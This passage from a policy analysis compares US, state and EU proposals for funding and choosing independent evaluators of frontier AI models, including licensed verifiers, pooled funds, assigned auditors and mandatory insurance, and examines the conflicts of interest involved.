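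The bill contains a form of back-check. The Under Secretary may order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings. The order can go to the developer, which would have to obtain the assessment, or to "a licensed IVO", which could be read as letting the Under Secretary pick a different IVO, a small element of assignment. The bill does not settle who would pay for the second assessment, and it does not require the Under Secretary to order any. An IVO would therefore know only that someone might check its work, unlike the auditors in Gujarat, who knew that someone would repeat a fifth of their readings.

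### Licences in place of lawsuits

Studies of company auditors suggest that fear of lawsuits helps keep them honest, and the July bill would remove most of that fear for IVOs. A licensed IVO would be immune from claims over losses caused by a catastrophic risk of a model it had assessed. The only exception covers death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence.

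The bill counts a disaster as catastrophic if it involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. If specialist evaluators were liable for such a disaster, a single successful claim could bankrupt any of them, and few would accept the work, so the bill relies instead on the threat of losing the licence. The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence if the models it has verified turn out not to be safe enough, unless the IVO had identified the problem and the developer failed to act on its advice.

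The earlier inequality can be used to estimate how strong that threat would have to be. Suppose an IVO has two clients, each paying $10 million a year, and looks three years ahead. A harsh report raises the chance of losing one client by 30 percentage points, so leniency is worth 30% of that client's $30 million, or $9 million. Revocation would lose the IVO all its income, or $60 million. The IVO would therefore expect to lose money by being lenient if doing so carried more than a 15% chance of revocation.

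That would be a high chance for something so hard to detect. An unsafe model may cause no visible harm for years, and without a disaster or a second assessment the Under Secretary would have little evidence to act on. Losing a licence is a serious penalty, but the threat is not credible without the bill's optional back-checks. The licensing official might also hesitate to revoke the licence of one of only three or four IVOs, because its clients would need another IVO at short notice.

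### No cap, levy or assignment

| | SB 813 | FRONTIER Act (July), compliance audit | FRONTIER Act (July), IVO assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must have one | Nobody | Large developers | Very large developers |
| Who chooses | The company | The developer | The developer, among licensed IVOs |
| Payment by the company | Allowed at reasonable market rates | Allowed | Not addressed |
| Contingent payment | Barred | Barred | Left to regulations |
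| Disclosure of funding | Relevant changes, yearly | Conflicts of interest | Funding sources and revenue |
| Numerical cap | None | None | None |
| Levy to pay for evaluations | None | None | None |
| Assignment | None | None | None, except perhaps for extra assessments |

The July bill would require large developers to pay the Under Secretary a fee covering the cost of registering them. They could not lawfully build or run a frontier model without paying it. The fee could not cover the cost of licensing IVOs, let alone the evaluations, because the bill ties it to the expenses of the registration subsection. Changing a few words would extend it to the expenses of the whole act. The penalty for not registering would then need to rise too, since $10,000 a day is $3.65 million a year, which might not deter a company spending billions on AI.

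The Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, would report every year on IVOs' independence from the industry and recommend changes. This is sensible because the market for IVOs barely exists. The first report would be due within a year of the bill becoming law, so Congress could still change the rules before any developer had to have an IVO. But that report could contain little evidence of how IVOs behave once developers are their clients.

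Some of the bill's supporters have a stake in it. Andrew Freedman, who heads Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, praised the prospect of "a competitive market of independent verifiers" in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. Freedman also wanted verifiers to be accountable for real-world outcomes, which is in tension with immunity from lawsuits. Competition made credit ratings worse when issuers chose the rating agency, so whether IVOs' customers want an accurate report matters more than how many IVOs are licensed.

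Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, called the bill a meaningful step forward but argued that oversight would begin too late without records made at the time and "truly independent verification". The article appeared in a trade magazine for accountants, whose firms would profit from more compulsory auditing. Its point about records is still a good one because, however auditors are paid, those who arrive after a year of decisions depend on what the developer chose to write down.

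### The bills of November and December

The July version would also have blocked states from imposing new duties on developers over third-party audits. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office named the laws this provision targeted, including California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. All three states have enacted laws on frontier developers' transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. The July bill would have made it hard for a state to assign auditors to developers, for example. SB 813 would probably have survived, since it imposes no duties on developers.

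Lori Trahan, the leading Democrat on the FRONTIER Act, released a summary of a revised version on 19 November, according to Targeted News Service. Two weeks later Senator Adam Schiff introduced a rival bill, the MONITOR Act, and three members of the House have published a discussion draft of a third, the SAFE AI Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three. None would override stronger state laws, so the revised FRONTIER Act no longer contains the July version's restriction on them. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, no longer formally co-leads the bill but is still in talks with Trahan.

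Their comparison deals more with who would test the models than with who would pay the testers, but the first question affects the second. Both the revised FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act rely on IVOs. The MONITOR Act would require government approval before a developer could release an advanced model. If approval depended on an IVO's report, the developer would have far more at stake than under the FRONTIER Act, which sets no binding federal safety standards. For a model expected to earn $500 million a month (an invented figure), a report that delayed release by two months would cost the developer $1 billion, perhaps a hundred times the IVO's fee. A ban on contingent payment would still be necessary, but even with one, the developer would have a strong incentive to find a quick, lenient IVO. Who chooses the IVO therefore matters more when its report has greater legal effect.

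The SAFE AI Act avoids that difficulty by putting government evaluators inside the companies to test models before the companies use them internally or release them. No developer would choose its evaluator, but the public budget would have to pay for the evaluators. If the American testing centre had to keep five people at each of six developers, at $250,000 a person, it would spend $7.5 million a year on them, three-quarters of its current funding, and have ten people left for all its other work. Most of the bill's measures would not start for 18 months, so Congress would have time to find the money, though it might not do so.

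Government evaluators would also answer to a Commerce Secretary who could block a release, and would be subject to what the administration in office wanted from the industry. A company that cannot buy a lenient report might still lobby for one, but it would have to go through officials whom Congress can question, which it would not have to do under a private contract with an evaluator.

### Europe's rules for outside assessors

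Developers that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models agree to have qualified independent evaluators test models that pose systemic risks. The code allows exceptions, for example when a developer has searched early and found nobody suitable. The developer finds and chooses the evaluator, as in the American proposals. Unlike those proposals, the AI Act also lets the Commission appoint its own experts to examine a model. The Commission can therefore check a model whose developer chose a lenient evaluator, provided it has the money and is willing to use this power.

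The Digital Services Act, an older EU law, is more exact about payment. The largest online platforms and search engines must pay for an independent audit every year, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must not have sold the platform other services related to the subject of the audit in the 12 months before it, and must promise not to sell any in the 12 months after. It also may not audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row.

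The European rule limits other services, whereas neither SB 813 nor the FRONTIER Act lists any that an evaluator may not sell. This omission is more serious than it looks in the July bill, because an IVO must recommend corrections and then judge whether the developer's response is adequate. Unless the regulations prevented it, an IVO with a consulting arm could recommend a correction, sell it and approve the result. The European rule would still not cover Accenture's case, because Accenture's income from Claude comes from customers other than the developer.

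### Auditors by 31 December

Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The deadline implements the voluntary accord that the companies signed with President Trump in September. Hashim and colleagues also reported the deadline, which the president's Super Intelligence Force set.

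The reported terms don't specify who counts as an outside auditor, whether the government can reject a company's choice, what else the auditor may sell to the company, or how the company should set the fee. Anthropic could plausibly name Accenture, which it already pays. A developer could also hire the firm that audits its accounts, which would know the company well but would have a large existing fee to protect.

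The timetable makes a careful choice of auditor less likely. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. Each company must therefore hire an auditor before it knows what controls are required, and an auditor bidding in December cannot know how much work the audit will involve. A fixed price could easily turn out too low for a thorough audit. If the companies agree to revise the fees once the standards appear, the auditors will be negotiating their pay with the companies just as they begin to audit them.

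## Proposals for pooled funds, assigned auditors and mandatory insurance

The six companies in the White House accord will each hire their own auditor. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that they have also set dates in January for board reviews. Three other proposals would have developers pay into a common fund that chooses the evaluators. A fourth would require developers to buy liability insurance, so that the insurer judging their safety loses money if its judgement is wrong.

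### Three designs for a common fund

In July 2025, Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie proposed an AI Assessment Fund in Tech Policy Press. Developers would join voluntarily, and the Frontier Model Forum would bring the founding members together. Each company might pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which Koivula and Tlaie estimated at roughly $10 million to $50 million for the top companies at the time. Donors could also contribute. An independent nonprofit would choose and pay the assessors, and would move them to a different company after a set period.

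The plan includes a protected channel for assessors to report interference and sanctions for companies that retaliate. But it has no rule on who approves the fund's budget or what assessors may publish. Even if a developer no longer chose or paid its assessor, it could still insist on a confidentiality agreement that kept the findings private.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors, pay them from an opt-in industry fee and assign them to audits. Developers would need a reason to pay an opt-in fee, such as a report that customers or courts take seriously. Garcia and Siegel Singh argue that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the expertise and independence of federal agencies, so they want government to oversee private auditors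 rather than test models itself. The same argument counts against their clearinghouse, because a president could also pressure an agency that assigns auditors.

Kalkar and colleagues describe the most detailed design, a compulsory fund that would work as follows:

1. A law would require companies to pay in advance. Each company's fee would depend on the expected work, including how much its models change, how much access evaluators need and how complex the assessment is.
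2. A publicly accountable body would approve the fees and the budget, as the SEC does for the PCAOB. An independent auditor would check the accounts every year.
3. Evaluators would bid by submitting a plan for the evaluation. A committee would first judge each bidder's expertise and security, and would compare prices only among the bids that passed.
4. The fund would pay at milestones, such as the end of data collection and delivery of the final assessment. It would accept the work if certified evaluators had done it and had followed their approved plan.
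5. The company and the body that licenses evaluators would receive the full report. The public would get a statement of what the evaluation covered, its overall result and its limitations, along with anonymous findings drawn from many evaluations.

Under these publication rules, a developer could not hide a bad result from the authorities, but outsiders would still have to take most conclusions on trust. METR at least published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss.

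The fund would keep a protected reserve for replication, retesting and responses to incidents. It would release this money when there were documented signs of risk, and neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto the work. Gujarat's back-checks stopped after the trial, possibly for lack of money, and a reserve would guard against that. Separate accounts would cover ordinary evaluations, public reporting, administration, and grants for new evaluators and shared methods.

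This fund lacks one useful feature of the Gujarat trial, extra pay for accuracy. It would pay evaluators for following their plans. Kalkar and colleagues would reward accuracy indirectly, by having reviews of an evaluator's past work considered when new work is assigned. That may be sensible while many evaluation questions have no agreed answer.

| | AI Assessment Fund | Federal clearinghouse | Compulsory fund |
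|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | Voluntary, perhaps 0.05% of AI capital spending | Opt-in fee | Compulsory fee based on workload |
| Administrator | Independent nonprofit | Federal body | Separately governed unit of the licensing body |
| Who assigns evaluators | The fund | The clearinghouse | A committee, under published rules |
| How companies could end the money | By leaving | By opting out | By persuading legislators to change the law |

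### What happens when one developer refuses

Suppose six developers together spend $300 billion a year on AI and pay into a fund at the 0.05% rate. The fund would receive $150 million a year. The last column of the table shows what the other five would owe if developer A refused to pay and they covered the gap in proportion to their spending. All the spending figures are invented.

| Developer | AI capital spending | Payment at 0.05% | Share of fund | Payment without A |
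|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100bn | $50m | 33.3% | None |
| B | $80bn | $40m | 26.7% | $60m |
| C | $60bn | $30m | 20.0% | $45m |
| D | $30bn | $15m | 10.0% | $22.5m |
| E | $20bn | $10m | 6.7% | $15m |
| F | $10bn | $5m | 3.3% | $7.5m |

In a voluntary scheme, A's refusal would either cut the fund to $100 million or raise everyone else's bill by half. In the second case, B would owe $60 million to a fund that examined B's models but not those of its largest rival, and might leave too. If B left, C's bill would rise to $75 million, two and a half times the original amount. A could also gain influence without leaving, since the administrator would know that a harsh report on A could cost the fund a third of its income.

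In a compulsory scheme, A would still owe $50 million. Interest at the PCAOB's annual rate of 6% would add only $3 million a year, a small sum for a company of that size. An unpaid AI levy could also bar A from releasing new models, much as an overdue PCAOB levy can block a clean audit opinion. If A expected a new model to earn $500 million a month, a one-month delay would cost ten times the fee. Advance payment would also let evaluations continue while A disputed its bill.

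Developer A's share is more than double a 15% per-payer cap. This matters much less in a compulsory fund, because A cannot threaten to withhold its payment. A cap is more useful in a voluntary fund, but six developers paying at most 15% each could supply only 90% of the money, so the rest would have to come from elsewhere.

If the fee depends on capital spending, a developer that rents its computing power may pay little even if its models are among the most capable. Total spending on computing, whether owned or rented, would be a fairer basis. The workload formula avoids this problem, but if greater access needs raise the fee, a developer has one more reason to argue that its evaluator needs less access.

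### Insurance in place of a fee

Even an evaluator assigned by a fund loses little money when a model it approved causes harm. Gabriel Weil, a law professor and fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, proposes compulsory liability insurance instead in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026). The government would set a minimum level of cover, and an insurer would assess each developer, set a premium, require safety improvements and pay claims. The insurer could hire its own specialists or pay an independent evaluator.

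These proposals have good precedents. Fire insurers backed the founding of Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 because they needed honest assessments of electrical equipment. Product makers now pay it for tests. Weil argues that this works because the buyers of a product are usually the people it might hurt. Many victims of an AI-enabled attack, however, would never have bought anything from the developer. Koivula and Tlaie cite a similar precedent for their fund. After a German brewery's boiler exploded in 1865, local businessmen set up an association that inspected and insured boilers.

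An insurer with several clients might also pay for safety work that no single client would fund. The Institute's blog, LawAI, compares this to fire insurance. A fire-resistant house protects its neighbours too, and an insurer that covers the whole neighbourhood captures much more of that benefit than one homeowner does.

Insurers have so far shown limited enthusiasm for this role. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* reports that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked for official permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* argues that insurers are holding back because they cannot see which models their customers use or whether the promised controls exist. It adds that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and that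 cyber insurers never developed a way to verify customers' security.

Weil replies that insurers covered satellite launches and nuclear reactors before they had any history of losses, and that they can charge more when a developer is hard to assess. Both examples are fair, but insurers could still refuse to sell the cover that the law requires developers to buy. If no insurer offered the minimum amount, the government would have to lower it, provide the cover itself or stop the developers from operating.

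Very large losses are a bigger problem. If a catastrophe that would cost $500 billion has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening in any year, the expected damage is $500 million a year. But an insurer whose policy pays at most $5 billion expects to lose only $5 million a year from it, so the premium would reflect just 1% of the risk. Weil acknowledges this and limits the proposal to harms that private capital can pay for, but argues that better security and containment would also reduce the chance of larger disasters.

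There are several ideas for the rest:

- Every developer could owe a share of the damage from a catastrophe that any of them caused, as owners of American nuclear reactors do. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) suggests that developers would then monitor one another, and might set up a mutual insurer as many of the largest American law firms have.
- Trout (2024) would have the government cover AI disasters directly and charge large developers a compulsory premium based on their risk.
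- Developers could issue catastrophe bonds, whose investors earn interest but lose their money if a defined disaster occurs. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* notes that regulators could require a minimum amount.

These schemes raise more money, but all have limits. Trout notes that even governments could not pay for an existential catastrophe. According to Weil, America's public backstop for terrorism insurance caps payouts at $100 billion a year, while COVID-19 cost the country an estimated $16 trillion. A government that insured developers would still need trustworthy evaluations to estimate their risks and set premiums.

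Insurers also have a reason to be lenient, because the developer would choose the insurer. Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing a $5 billion claim. A fair premium would be at least $50 million a year. A rival insurer that convinced itself the risk was half as large could win the contract at $30 million. It would have about a 90% chance of going ten years without a claim, in which case it would collect $300 million and appear to be the better judge of risk. The people who set the price might have left before a claim arrived.

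Weil would counter this by requiring insurers to hold enough capital, disclose their risk assessments and face liability for false ones, and by leaving part of each loss with the developer. Weil argues that the government would not need AI expertise to do this. That seems too optimistic, since a regulator cannot know how much capital is enough without some idea of how likely claims are. Insurance looks most useful for losses frequent enough to expose bad pricing within a few years.

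### The case for letting developers choose

Supporters of licensed competition want the government to set safety goals and license private organisations that compete to check whether developers meet them. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed such "regulatory markets" for AI in 2023, according to King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation. Weil describes a related proposal by Dean Ball, which the nonprofit Fathom turned into model legislation. In Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, companies opt in to verification to earn a trusted signal and legal clarity. Fathom's *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI* proposes starting with the states, and says a federal authority such as NIST could later set the goals and approve the verification organisations.

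Their best argument is about expertise. Legislators know less than developers about how frontier models work, and fixed rules go out of date. King expects a market for evaluators to attract former AI engineers, insurance veterans and staff from government institutes. A developer also knows which evaluators understand its systems, while an administrator could assign one that needs a month to learn the basics. Kalkar and colleagues would reduce that risk by judging competence before price and letting a company object to an unqualified evaluator.

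King also argues that slow, incompetent or expensive IVOs would lose business to competitors, and that the Commerce Department could revoke the licence of any that did biased or shoddy work. Developers dislike slow and incompetent evaluators, but they may also dislike strict ones, and competition gave credit-rating agencies a reason to please the companies that paid them. Under the compulsory fund, evaluators would still compete, but they would have to satisfy a committee with no product to sell rather than the developers.

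Whether licensing can keep IVOs honest depends on how much the government knows. Weil argues that a government able to catch lenient IVOs would have much less reason to outsource the work. This overstates the problem, because checking an evaluation usually takes fewer people than carrying one out, but the concern is fair and applies equally to the committee that would choose among bids. King wants Congress to invest heavily in the American testing centre, and notes that an earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act authorised $100 million a year for it, ten times its current budget.

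A fund could also be slow. Kalkar and colleagues report that leading developers release a new model about every two months on average. If it took six weeks to invite bids, choose an evaluator and agree on access, little time would remain for testing. A fund could avoid this by assigning an evaluator to a developer for several years instead of inviting new bids for each model. It could then replace the evaluator at the end of the term to limit familiarity between the two.

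Developers also have a legitimate security concern. Anyone who steals a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can run the model without the developer's safeguards, and each organisation with access is another possible target. A developer may therefore want to vet its own evaluator, though it could also use security as an excuse to reject a strict one. Kalkar and colleagues propose that the licensing body check evaluators' staff and security, and that sensitive material stay in controlled environments that limit copying.

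MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes how the nonprofit AVERI evaluated Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite without needing to hold its weights. The test ran inside a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer. Both sides could approve the code before the encrypted weights and test questions went in, and only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers. This setup kept Google from seeing the questions in advance and AVERI from copying the model. The approach is promising for tests made up of prompts, but it does not cover staff interviews or checks on whether a company followed its own safety rules.

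Some safeguards could work even if developers kept choosing their own evaluators. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for evaluators to keep full editorial control and refuse contingent rewards. It also says developers should not own or govern evaluators, or have other significant commercial business with them. The Forum published the letter on 18 September, the day Anthropic announced its evaluation partnership with Accenture. Accenture would have trouble meeting the condition on other business. The letter also asks developers to use several evaluators and let them report where they disagree, which would make a lenient evaluator less useful to a developer because a stricter one could publicly contradict it.

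### What assignment leaves unsolved

Assigning auditors requires enough good evaluators to choose from. If the $150 million fund spent half its money on staff at $300,000 each, it could employ 250 people. The field has only a few hundred specialists, so a large new fund could easily bid up salaries without getting many more evaluations. At the event covered in Fathom's *Congressional Briefing*, Brundage compared the field with the PCAOB, which is much larger.

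The grants for new evaluators would help, but slowly. Kalkar and colleagues also want professional certificates and tests of evaluators' skill, but acknowledge that the institutions to run them do not yet exist. Until more people qualify, conflict-of-interest rules could leave a committee with only one or two candidates for a specialised job. With so few replacements available, the administrator would hesitate to drop a poor evaluator, as a licensing official might.

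An administrator that chooses every evaluator is also an attractive target for influence. Kalkar and colleagues propose keeping companies and evaluators out of the fund's governance. Excluding evaluators is as important as excluding companies, because evaluators would gain from larger fees and more compulsory work. Kalkar and Rumman Chowdhury, another of the paper's four authors, are affiliated with Humane Intelligence, an AI evaluation company that could benefit from such a fund.

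Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed a different kind of administrator, an industry standards body that would test models before release. The idea grew out of a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. His model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that oversees American stockbrokers and gets most of its funding from them. Such a body could have ample expertise and steady funding. But if the developers wrote its rules and chose its leaders, it might not be independent of the companies being evaluated, even if it assigned the evaluators.

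Putting the administrator inside government is also risky, because a fund that needed political approval for its budget could be drawn into the same kind of informal reporting to the White House that PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) describes at the American testing centre. Kalkar and colleagues suggest it may be wise to protect the licensing body from political shifts, but also want a publicly accountable body to control the fund's budget. Fixed terms and published reasons for each assignment would make interference easier to spot but would not rule it out.

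CFR's *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* proposes dividing funding by function. Only neutral, non-industry money would pay for defining what counts as "safe" and "tested", while developers could fund testing tools that every evaluator would use. This would limit the damage if developers captured the body that ran the tools, because they would not control what counts as a pass. It would also need a reliable source of neutral money, which is hard to find.

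Developers would still control most of the evidence under any of these funds. Kalkar and colleagues would let an arbitrator make binding decisions when a company refused an evaluator's request. They would also let evaluators report that they had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so that a company could not pass by withholding information. These powers need to be set in law, since a member of a voluntary fund could leave to avoid a request. Even with a law, an evaluator cannot ask for a document it does not know exists. The protected reserve could pay a second evaluator to repeat the work, but if both relied on the same incomplete records, they could easily make the same mistake.
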